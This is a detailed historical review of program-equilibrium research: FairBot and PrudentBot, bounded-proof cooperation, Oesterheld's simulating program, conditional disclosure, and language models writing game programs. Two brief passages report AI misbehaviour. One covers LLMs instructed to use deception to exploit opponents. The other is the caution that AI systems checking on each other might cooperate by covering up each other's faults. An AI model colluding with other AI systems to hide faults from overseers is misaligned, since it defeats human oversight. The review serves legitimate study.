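| | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against the self-recognising program |
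|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Self-recognising program** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues used a deliberately silly example to answer people who would count it in FairBot's favour that it doesn't exploit a trusting opponent. A person with a cold who goes out will infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly won't. The payoffs can form a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would go out and spread the cold to reciprocate.

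PrudentBot has to test how its opponent treats a third program. A program that based its move only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move against it could not cooperate with FairBot and defect against a program that always cooperates. If it cooperated with FairBot, PA could prove that FairBot cooperates in return, and PA can prove the same about the program that always cooperates.

### Working out the moves

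FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler modal agents. One can therefore calculate the moves with Kripke semantics, a method from modal logic, without searching for proofs. LaVictoire and colleagues published a program that does this.

The calculation goes through levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "PA proves $\varphi$" counts as true if $\varphi$ holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so there everything counts as provable. For PA+1, the calculation ignores what happens at level 0. The moves eventually stop changing, and those are the moves that the programs make:

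| Level | FairBot against one that always defects | PrudentBot against one that always cooperates | PrudentBot and FairBot against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | C | C | C, C |
| **1** | D | C | C, C |
| **2** | D | D | C, C |
| **3 and above** | D | D | C, C |

The first column shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. FairBot defects against a defector, but only from level 1 up. Proving that it defects requires knowing that PA doesn't prove the false statement that a defector cooperates, which requires assuming that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot used PA for both of its tests, FairBot would fail one of them because of its C at level 0, and the two would defect against each other. PrudentBot would defect against a copy of itself for the same reason.

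Unlike two imitators, two modal agents always have exactly one possible pair of moves. But no modal agent is best against all others. A program that Barasz and colleagues called TrollBot cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with a program that always defects, so any agent that gains TrollBot's cooperation does badly against the defector. They compared such obstacles to the impossibility results of Anderlini and Canning.

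### Cooperation between different texts

An extra space is enough to make two self-recognising programs defect, but it doesn't stop FairBots from cooperating. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, a FairBot written in BASIC would even cooperate with one defined by Kleene's recursion theorem. The two programs can also use different axioms, as long as both systems can prove the statements needed for the argument from Löb's theorem.

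Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA can prove that they always make the same moves. The self-recognising program is therefore not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its exact copy but not with a rewritten version that does the same thing.

This doesn't contradict Nakayama's proof that no program can recognise every program equivalent to a given one. FairBot doesn't have to settle every case, because it defects whenever it finds no proof. It may therefore defect against an opponent that would have cooperated, if the proof is too long or doesn't exist.

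FairBot and PrudentBot still cooperate only with certain kinds of program. For example, they defect against a self-recognising program because it defects against them. In games with several good outcomes, programs modelled on these two would also have to aim for the same one. Barasz and colleagues left this as an open problem, along with games with three or more players.

### What the 2014 papers credit

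Both papers quote J. V. Howard's account of Rapoport's argument at length, so at least some of the authors had read his article. They credit Howard and McAfee with the exact-copy program, which LaVictoire and colleagues say the two "independently proposed". They write that Tennenholtz later "reproduced this result" and observed that it is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. "Reproduced" leaves open whether Tennenholtz knew the earlier work, but his references suggest that he didn't.

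The papers credit later results to Fortnow, to Kalai and coauthors, to Monderer and Tennenholtz, and to Peters and Szentes. They cite van der Hoek and colleagues for the closest earlier attempt at cooperation between different programs, and Slepnev for the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

This history has some small errors. It introduces Binmore's 1987 exchange of Gödel numbers and then describes Howard and McAfee as working "in this context", although McAfee's paper is from 1984. It also describes Tennenholtz's program as using quining, which the program doesn't need.

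A larger gap is that neither paper cites Rubinstein's folk theorem or Nakayama's families of programs, an earlier answer to the problem of the extra space. Both also omit Danielson, whose 1992 reciprocal cooperator, like PrudentBot, was meant to cooperate only with opponents that return cooperation and punish defection. The reciprocal cooperator earns the same as PrudentBot against a program that always cooperates, one that always defects, and its own copy.

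The authors said they were inspired by some philosophical alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory, and did not present their work as growing out of the earlier academic research on program equilibrium. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. The two disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the authors considered analogous to a prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other. They cited a book by Gary Drescher and a paper by Alex Altair for the alternatives.

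This fits the forum's record. Slepnev published the proof-seeking programs two years before the post on Tennenholtz, so that idea can't have come from the academic papers. By 2014 the authors knew those papers and used them to put their results in context and explain what was new.

### Who first put the history together

Whether the 2014 papers were the first to cite McAfee, J. V. Howard and Tennenholtz together depends on earlier reference lists:

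| | McAfee | J. V. Howard | Tennenholtz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rubinstein, 1998** | Yes | Yes | Not yet published |
| **Fortnow, December 2008** | No | No | Yes |
| **Peters and Szentes, 2009 working paper** | No | No | Yes |
| **Kalai and colleagues, 2010** | No | No | Yes |
| **Van der Hoek and colleagues, 2011** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Slepnev's forum post, 2012** | No | No | Yes |
| **Barasz and colleagues, January 2014** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

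Barasz and colleagues' list is the earliest known to include McAfee, J. V. Howard and Tennenholtz. They thanked LessWrong readers for comments on a preprint, so the version announced in June 2013 may already have cited all three. Wärneryd named McAfee, Binmore and Howard together in 2009, and if he also cited Tennenholtz, he credited all three several years earlier.

The parts of the history were already in print in Rubinstein's textbook and in the article by van der Hoek and colleagues, which appeared online in December 2011.

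That article is also the most likely way for Barasz and colleagues to have found Howard. Michael Wooldridge, one of its three authors, had written an introduction to program equilibrium that a reader of Slepnev's 2012 post recommended. Anyone who read Howard would have found the note about McAfee. Barasz and colleagues could also have found Howard through Anderlini's 1990 article, which they cite too.

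At least one of the 2014 authors seems to have learned what was in McAfee's typescript from a source other than Howard's note. LaVictoire and colleagues knew that McAfee had used a formula from recursion theory, which the note doesn't mention. They also gave the typescript's date, 1984, which is missing from the reference list of January 2014.

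## 2016 to 2026: research that draws on both lines

A FairBot that stops its search at some proof length can run on a computer, but it isn't obvious that two copies of it still cooperate. Each seems to need a proof about the other first, and both searches could reach the limit without finding one.

### Proofs of limited length

Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the result in 2019. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the copies would cooperate, and all of them either guessed wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Andrew Critch was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had hosted the 2013 workshop on modal agents.

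Write $\Box_k\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters". Critch's version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement $p(k)$ about a number $k$:

$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big), \quad\text{then } \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\, p(k) \quad\text{for some } \hat{k}.$$

The length $f(k)$ must grow sufficiently faster than the logarithm of $k$. For FairBot, let $p(k)$ be the statement "FairBot with limit $k$ cooperates with its copy", and let $f(k) = k$. If $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds. FairBot therefore cooperates with its copy whenever $k$ is above $\hat{k}$.

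The proof follows the usual one for Löb's theorem, but keeps track of lengths:

1. Choose a length $g(k)$ that is much greater than $\log k$ and much smaller than $f(k)$. Construct a statement $\psi(k)$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$".
2. Suppose $\psi(k)$ has such a proof. A somewhat longer proof can establish that it does, and combining the two gives a proof of $p(k)$ with fewer than $f(k)$ characters. By assumption, $p(k)$ is then true.
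3. Step 2 shows that if $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$ is true. But this is just what $\psi(k)$ states. The system has therefore proved $\psi(k)$ for all large $k$ at once, in a fixed number of characters.
4. To turn this general proof into one for a particular $k$, one adds a few lines and writes out the number $k$, which takes about $\log k$ characters. For large $k$ the result is shorter than $g(k)$, so $\psi(k)$ has a short enough proof, and $p(k)$ follows.

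The search can find a proof within its limit of $k$ characters because the programs don't have to write out "I prove that you prove that I prove" and so on. They need only one general proof and the number $k$, and even a limit of $10^{100}$ characters takes only 333 binary digits to write.

Critch extended the result to programs with different texts. It covers any two programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the opponent will cooperate, provided that each searches long enough and allows for longer proofs when its opponent's text is longer. This property alone doesn't protect a program from exploitation, since a program that always cooperates also has it. PrudentBot lacks the property because it also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a defector. A version of PrudentBot with limited proof length was still an open problem in 2022.

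The idea for the theorem came from the modal-agent side. Critch credited the 2014 papers with making such cooperation seem plausible, and thanked Paul Christiano, one of their authors, for believing that a result like this should exist. Critch cited Tennenholtz, Fortnow, and Peters and Szentes mainly for contrast, calling the programs of Tennenholtz and Fortnow fragile because they compare texts, and those of Peters and Szentes impossible to compute. The second criticism is too harsh for the contracts Peters and Szentes use in equilibrium, which only compare codes.

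### The benefit of the doubt

By 2022 Critch was at the University of California, Berkeley, writing with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell of its Center for Human-Compatible AI. They renamed the limited FairBot "DUPOC", for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", and compared it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

With high limits, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, while two CUPODs defect, as they also do without a limit. Yet CUPOD seems friendlier, because it defects only when it has proved that the opponent will defect, and so never exploits an opponent. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, some 95 per cent expected them to defect.

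The limit matters even in simple cases. A CUPOD that can search only proofs of up to 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof about that program is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof of defection and defects too.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Each program looks like the other with C and D swapped, but Critch and colleagues could not assume that the proof checker treats the two letters alike. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues used a "transposition argument" to settle the question for a proof system they specified in full.

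Such an argument works if swapping the letters turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. A proof that CUPOD cooperates then becomes a proof that DUPOC defects, so either both programs find a proof or neither does. If both did, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, so both proofs would have false conclusions. A sound system has no such proofs, so neither program finds one and both make their default moves, as conjectured.

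With J. V. Howard's payoffs and high limits, the two programs earn the following:

| | Against DUPOC | Against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 0 | 1 |

A player who has to choose between these two programs gets 2 more from DUPOC, whichever of them the opponent submits.

A probabilistic version of DUPOC cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$. Two copies both cooperate with probability at least $2q - 1$, or $q^2$ if their random choices are independent. For $q = 0.9$, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.81.

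The search is a bigger practical problem. Critch and colleagues let the programs look for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order, and with Python's 100 printable characters there are already $10^{20}$ strings of length ten. They pointed out that the programs can use any order, and that if both check the proof of the cooperation theorem first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works well when the programmers can foresee the opponent, but against an unfamiliar program someone still has to find the proof. Duclaux and colleagues verified all their results with the proof-checking software Lean, though some of these results depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

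Critch and colleagues also wanted to apply the theorem to organisations that can read each other's rules. They drafted a statement for two institutions to sign after inspecting each other, which predicts that both will cooperate. The prediction comes true without a contract or added penalties because each institution's own rules already commit it to cooperating once it is convinced that the other will.

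### Copying instead of proving

Caspar Oesterheld's article *Robust program equilibrium* went back to simulation because an opponent's program may be too complicated to prove much about. It appeared in 2018 in *Theory and Decision*, which had published J. V. Howard's article thirty years earlier. Oesterheld's program cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

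Suppose the opponent always defects. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon$ and defects with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, the defector earns

$$3\varepsilon + 1(1 - \varepsilon) = 1 + 2\varepsilon.$$

Two copies of Oesterheld's program always cooperate and get 2 each. A player who switches to constant defection gets less than 2 if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for example, the defector gets 1.1.

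A player could also switch to a program that cooperates with some probability $c$. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)c$, and the player who switched gets

$$1 - c + 2\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)c\big) = 1 + 2\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)c.$$

For $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, this payoff rises with $c$ and reaches 2 when $c = 1$. No program can earn more than 2 against Oesterheld's program, so two copies of it are in equilibrium.

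These numbers match those from the infinitely repeated game, where defecting earned an average of $3 - 2\delta$, with $\delta$ measuring the players' patience. Setting $\delta = 1 - \varepsilon$ gives $1 + 2\varepsilon$. Oesterheld compared the program to TIT-FOR-TAT, where the next simulation down takes the place of the previous round. Other strategies for repeated two-player games can become programs in the same way and keep many of their properties.

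| Opponent | Oesterheld's program gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Its own copy** | 2 | 2 |
| **One that always cooperates** | 2 | 2 |
| **One that always defects** | $1 - \varepsilon$ | $1 + 2\varepsilon$ |
| **The self-recognising program** | $1 - \varepsilon$ | $1 + 2\varepsilon$ |

The program treats opponents alike if they act alike, so extra spaces in an opponent's code make no difference. Its drawback is that it loses a little to defectors, whereas FairBot loses nothing. Neither program exploits one that always cooperates.

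Oesterheld's program and FairBot can cooperate with each other. Let $p$ be "Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate with FairBot". If FairBot can prove $p$, it cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates too, whether it stops at once or copies FairBot, so $p$ is true. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can prove $p$, so both cooperate.

Oesterheld cites academic work by J. V. Howard, Anderlini, Tennenholtz, and van der Hoek and colleagues, as well as Critch's theorem. A footnote mentions an earlier version of the program that Jessica Taylor posted in an online forum comment. Instead of running the opponent, Taylor's version queries an imaginary oracle for the probability that the opponent will cooperate. The simulation method therefore also has roots in the forums, although it does not use provability logic.

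### Telling secrets only to the right program

Forges had shown what players with private information can achieve through conditional commitments. One condition is that no type of player can gain by posing as another. Suppose an item costs its seller 2 and is worth either 10 or 4 to a buyer, and only the buyer knows which. They would like to trade at a price of 6 if it is worth 10 and 3 if it is worth 4. But a buyer who values it at 10 could claim to value it at 4 and save 3, so this agreement violates Forges's condition.

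In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk in London removed the condition by letting players prove their type, as a buyer might by showing accounts that can't be forged. Each player's commitment device determines both the player's action and who learns the player's type. If every player submits the agreed device, the devices share their owners' types with each other and carry out the agreement. If one player submits a different device, the other devices still share types among themselves, but they reveal none to the deviator and hold that player to the lowest payoff they can.

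The equilibrium payoffs are then exactly those that are feasible and give each type at least what it could get if the others punished it in this way. They include the payoffs from every efficient outcome that players would accept. The problem in Peters and Szentes's example no longer arises, because Column cannot learn Row's type after breaking the agreement.

Being able to prove one's type is not always enough to avoid conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton described two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers a division but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If the second is strong, it rejects the offer and they fight, though both would be better off with a division that reflected its strength. The second country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that the first could attack, so it keeps them out.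 Conditional disclosure lets the second country admit inspectors on the condition that the first country's device is committed not to attack.

These devices recognise each other by identity, like those of Kalai and colleagues, so they would punish a device that behaved the same way but was written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program based on Oesterheld's. It simulates the other programs to check whether they disclose their information and keep to the agreement. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it stops simulating and does both itself without checking. The copies of the program share a random signal, so they all stop at the same depth of simulation.

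A deviator can sometimes exploit the programs when they go ahead unconditionally, so the equilibrium is only approximate. If $u$ is the highest payoff in the game, nobody can gain more than

$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

by deviating. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 2 per cent of $u$.

A program that anyone can read may reveal its owner's secrets before it decides whether to disclose them. As one solution, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only the moves and the information they have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

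### Three players and separate coins

Oesterheld's method is hard to extend to three players because each program has to simulate two others. As with a program that simulates one opponent twice, the simulations are certain to end only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/2. For smaller $\varepsilon$, the probability that they end is the smaller solution of $h = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)h^2$, which is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the program halts only about one time in nineteen.

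Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this but may not provide enough information. Cooper and colleagues gave an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect and keep 8. If both cooperate, everyone gets 6. Player 1 can only take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other.

A player who defects gains 5 and loses only 3 if the other player defects in return, so that punishment alone deters no one. Player 1 has to take away another 3, and must therefore know who defected first. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

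Cooper and colleagues, who published their solution in 2025, had each program first work out which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. With shared random numbers, the program works as follows:

1. It reads down the list until it finds a number below $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so two rounds have already taken place.
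2. It runs all the programs on the list starting from 0.04. They find no earlier rounds and make their opening moves.
3. It runs them again on the list starting from 0.31. They find one earlier round, work out what happened in it, and respond.
4. It now knows the full history of both rounds and chooses its own move.

Each simulation has fewer earlier rounds to process, so the process always ends. The programs can't detect whether they are being simulated, just as players in a repeated game don't know which round will be the last. Player 1 now sees who defected first, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so the programs have to store results to keep the expected running time finite.

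This method gives programs that share random numbers a folk theorem for correlated play. If each program has its own random numbers, even some payoffs that need no correlation are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues illustrated this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing.
- If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

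Two pirates can thus limit the third to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so Tennenholtz's programs can sustain an equal split. These programs compare texts, and any change in a text is certain to trigger the punishment.

A program that simulates sees only a sample of what its opponent might do. Suppose the first pirate arranges to defect with probability 3/4. The other two each detect this with probability at most 3/4, and they do so independently. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so at most 9/16 of the time. In the remaining 7/16, a lone lawyer is no use, and the first pirate gets 14 or 10 depending on whether he defects. On average he gets

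$$\tfrac{9}{16} \cdot 9 + \tfrac{7}{16}\left(\tfrac34 \cdot 14 + \tfrac14 \cdot 10\right) = 10.75,$$

which is more than his fair share. If the others punish by defecting, he still gets about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues proved that no other program that learns about its opponents only by running them can sustain the equal split either, as long as the programs don't share random numbers.

Running an opponent more than once can help in some games. Suppose Row has 3 and can keep it or send it to Column, which doubles it to 6. Column can keep all 6 or return 4. Row wants to send the money only if Column will return some. If Column's program keeps everything with probability $g$ and Row's program simulates it once, Column gets on average

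$$(1-g)(2 + 4g) = 2 + 2g - 4g^2.$$

At $g = 1/4$ this is 2.25, so Column gains by sometimes cheating. If Row's program runs Column's twice and sends the money only if both simulations are fair, Column gets

$$(1-g)^2(2 + 4g) = 2 - 6g^2 + 4g^3,$$

which is never more than 2. Column then has no reason to cheat.

### Language models that write the programs

Most people who studied program games before 2025 analysed programs they had written themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, both at the University of Washington, had language models read and write the programs.

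They first tested whether models understand such code. The test used 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. A model read each strategy and predicted whether it would cooperate in all of ten rounds against an opponent that always does. To make sure the models weren't relying on names like "TitForTat", the researchers also removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Four of the models scored as follows:

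| | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, step-by-step reasoning | Disguised code, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small** | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 56.4% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |

The best model, o4-mini, scored 87.6 per cent on the original code and 84.2 per cent on the disguised code. All the models did worse on strategies that use random numbers. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The test is also easier than reading an opponent in a program game, because the strategies respond only to moves, not to another program's text.

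In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that received each other's code and played ten rounds of a game. Each model then saw the other's program and the results, and could write a new program. They did this ten times in each of ten separate runs. Some models were told only to maximise their score. Others were also told to avoid deception, or to use it where it helped.

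The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't do much better than them.

The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round of writing, and much less afterwards. The models still reacted to each other, but they now studied the opponent between games instead of having their programs do it during play. According to GPT-4o, which judged the programs, only 9.9 per cent of the later ones showed no response to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler, and many ended up as variants of TIT-FOR-TAT.

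Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kind of model would spread in a population where the more successful kinds multiply. In the Coin Game, models that maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, but so was one of deceptive models.

They called these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they compared only three kinds of model, not all the programs a player could submit. Each game also had ten rounds, so programs could reward and punish moves without reading any code, as TIT-FOR-TAT does. A one-shot dilemma would have better tested whether models can use the code itself to cooperate.

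### Programs that see only part of each other

Players often know something about an opponent's program without having its full text. For example, they may be able to ask it questions or know which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zürich or the research group EuroSafeAI, modelled this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted. The result is the ordinary program game if the distribution always puts all its weight on the true program, and the base game if the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits and so carries no information.

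Suppose a program can detect only that its opponent belongs to a family that includes both a conditional cooperator and a program that always defects. The program has to treat the two alike. If it cooperates with the family, the other player can switch to the defector and get 3 instead of 2. Nakayama's kinship-recognisers also cooperated with whole families, but all the members behaved the same way, so there was no defector to switch to.

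In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread. They caution that when AI systems are supposed to check on each other, cooperation could mean covering up each other's faults, so the designer may want them to know less about one another.

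### What the papers took from each line

Five of these papers have reference lists that show how unevenly the history travelled:

| | McAfee | J. V. Howard | Rubinstein's textbook | Tennenholtz | Kalai and coauthors | Modal-agent papers of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critch, 2016** | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Critch and colleagues, 2022** | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
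| **Cooper and colleagues, 2024 version** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025** | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

All five papers cite both lines, but for different purposes. Critch's theorem solves a problem that arose with modal agents. DiGiovanni and Clifton based their theorem on theorems by Forges and by Kalai and colleagues, and mentioned proof-based programs only in passing. Cooper and colleagues aimed to match Tennenholtz's folk theorem and treated proofs as a rival method that may not work on opponents such as large neural networks. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cited both lines as background.

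Critch and colleagues based their definitions of the games on Tennenholtz and on Kalai and coauthors, and their method on modal agents. They criticised Tennenholtz for inventing his own programming language, but conceded in a footnote that the earlier results may apply more widely than they had seemed to. The McAfee in their reference list is not the one in this report's title but A. McAfee, who cowrote an article on artificial intelligence in business.

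The 2014 papers credited both R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard. Everyone in the table cited at least one of those papers, but only Cooper and colleagues repeated the credit to McAfee and Howard. Duclaux and colleagues call the self-recognising program "Tennenholtz's CliqueBot", using the modal-agent papers' name for it but wrongly crediting Tennenholtz with inventing it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) also cites both lines, including Tennenholtz, Kalai and coauthors, and Forges from one, and LaVictoire and coauthors and Critch from the other.

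Several of these authors knew each other's work firsthand. Emery Cooper began the 2025 paper while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and Clifton worked, and Oesterheld found an error in an earlier version of one of their proofs. Much of the research that joins the two lines therefore came from a small circle of people interested in AI safety who read the economists, rather than from economists who had taken up modal agents.

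## 2014 to 2026: research that cites only the academic line

Few people read both lines, and others went on writing about conditional commitments without mentioning modal agents. Barasz and colleagues presented modal agents in January 2014, so only later papers can be said to omit them. Four fields seemed likely to contain such papers: contract theory, games with "codes of conduct", pricing algorithms that respond to each other, and smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

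A search of these fields found few papers that clearly cite only the academic line. Four papers can be classified from their complete reference lists. Two cite both Tennenholtz and Kalai et al. but no modal-agent paper. The other two, one on pricing algorithms and one on smart contracts, cite neither line.

### Rules for responding to moves

In both clear cases, players choose rules for responding to each other's moves. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a holiday, one of whom decides "I go on vacation if you go". Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, want players to put such rules into smart contracts, which nobody can change afterwards.

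In the prisoner's dilemma there are only four rules, the same four that Column had in Nigel Howard's first metagame: always cooperate (Cu), always defect (Du), imitate (I) and do the opposite (O). Here both players choose from them. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, the game looks like this:

| | Cu | Du | I | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cu** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Du** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
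| **I** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | none |
| **O** | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | none | no agreement |

As with the stable outcomes of van der Hoek and colleagues, an outcome can occur only if it obeys every player's rule. If one player imitates the other and the other does the opposite, no outcome obeys both rules. Both papers treat having no outcome as at least as bad for every player as any real outcome. If several outcomes obey the rules, the players agree on one only if it is at least as good for everyone as each of the others. Two imitators could both cooperate or both defect, but both prefer mutual cooperation, so they get 2 each. Two players who do the opposite could end up at (C, D) or (D, C), and they disagree about which is better.

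The game has two equilibria: both players imitate, or both always defect.

The two papers prove the same folk theorem for two players. An outcome of the base game results from some equilibrium exactly when it gives each player at least the pure maximin payoff. In the proof, each player's rule plays the agreed move if the other player does, and responds to any other move with whatever is worst for the player who made it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule copies the other player's move. Fortnow's punishing program also responds to the deviator's actual move, and his proof gives the same minimum payoff.

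Both papers cite the work of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues as earlier models of conditional commitment, but neither proof uses their theorems. Gudmundsson and Hougaard explain why they wanted something simpler. Even a game with two players and two moves allows infinitely many programs or devices, and each must specify how it responds to all the others, so four rules are much easier to write into a contract.

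### When contradictions become threats

With more players, contradictory rules let almost anything be an equilibrium. Suppose that three players, numbered 0, 1 and 2, each choose one of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and that the agreement is for everyone to choose 0. Each player adopts this rule:

- If both of the others choose 0, choose 0.
- Otherwise, choose the number that makes the total leave a remainder of $i$ when divided by 3, where $i$ is your own player number.

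A total has only one remainder, so any outcome other than the agreed one breaks at least two players' rules. A player who switches to a new rule can remove only one of these conflicts, so no new outcome becomes possible. Nobody gains by switching, because having no outcome counts as the worst result.

The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it holds even if the agreed outcome is terrible for everyone. Both papers find that every outcome is an equilibrium outcome when there are at least four players. Gudmundsson and Hougaard also prove this for three players if each has at least three moves.

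This couldn't happen in the commitment games of Kalai and colleagues, where a player can always decline to commit and secure the minimax payoff. In Gudmundsson and Hougaard's model, a player who fixes a move may leave the others with rules that contradict each other. They assign contradictions a low value, which they describe as a convention and not a punishment that anyone imposes. But in these equilibria, only this low value keeps players from deviating.

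Their remedy is to consider only *safe* rules, which give a player at least the maximin payoff whatever the others do. Imitation is safe in the prisoner's dilemma, while unconditional cooperation isn't. They also looked for safe rules in a game where four players have 20 units each and decide how much to contribute to a common project. If player $i$ contributes $a_i$, that player gets

$$u_i = 20 - a_i + 0.4\,(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4).$$

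Each of the four players gets 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes their full 20, but a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit they contribute. Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend contributing the average of what the others contribute, rounded down. If all four players use this rule, they can all contribute 20.

Now suppose one player never contributes. If the other three start at 20, each faces an average of 40/3, so they drop to 13, then to 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The free-rider ends up with 20 instead of 32.

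Gudmundsson and Hougaard also simulated 15 billion games, starting from a population of rules that never contribute. They repeatedly replaced the least successful rules with variants of the most successful, and the population moved towards rules like the one they recommend. But whenever several levels of contribution were consistent with the rules, the simulation used the highest, so it doesn't test whether players would coordinate on that level by themselves.

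### What modal agents would have added

Modal agents are another way to settle what two imitators do. FairBot, for example, cooperates with its copy because of Löb's theorem, without a separate instruction to choose the outcome both players prefer.

Modal agents also never contradict each other. Let FairBot play against a contrarian program that defects if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. The level-by-level calculation gives these moves:

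| Level | FairBot | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | C | D |
| **1** | D | D |
| **2 and above** | D | C |

FairBot defects and the contrarian cooperates. FairBot fails to match its opponent's move because Peano arithmetic cannot prove what that move will be. Programs like these remove the threat of having no outcome, and nobody has to decide how bad a contradiction is.

Still, neither paper needs proof search. Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose a coordinating contract that collects everyone's rules and deposits, computes an outcome and makes the payments. If no rule lowers its contribution when others contribute more, the contract can find the highest consistent outcome by starting from the highest contributions and working down, as in the example with 20 units. This takes much less computation than searching for proofs, and players who accept the contract don't need Löb's theorem.

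The omission matters more in Gudmundsson and Hougaard's conclusion, where they call Tennenholtz's exact-copy program fragile but compare their rules only with the work of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues. Modal agents and Oesterheld's simulating program were both meant to solve that fragility. Earlier in the paper, Gudmundsson and Hougaard cite both Oesterheld's work and a paper by Cooper and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues call simulation more practical than "proof-based approaches" in their abstract, so Gudmundsson and Hougaard had probably at least come across the idea of cooperation by proof.

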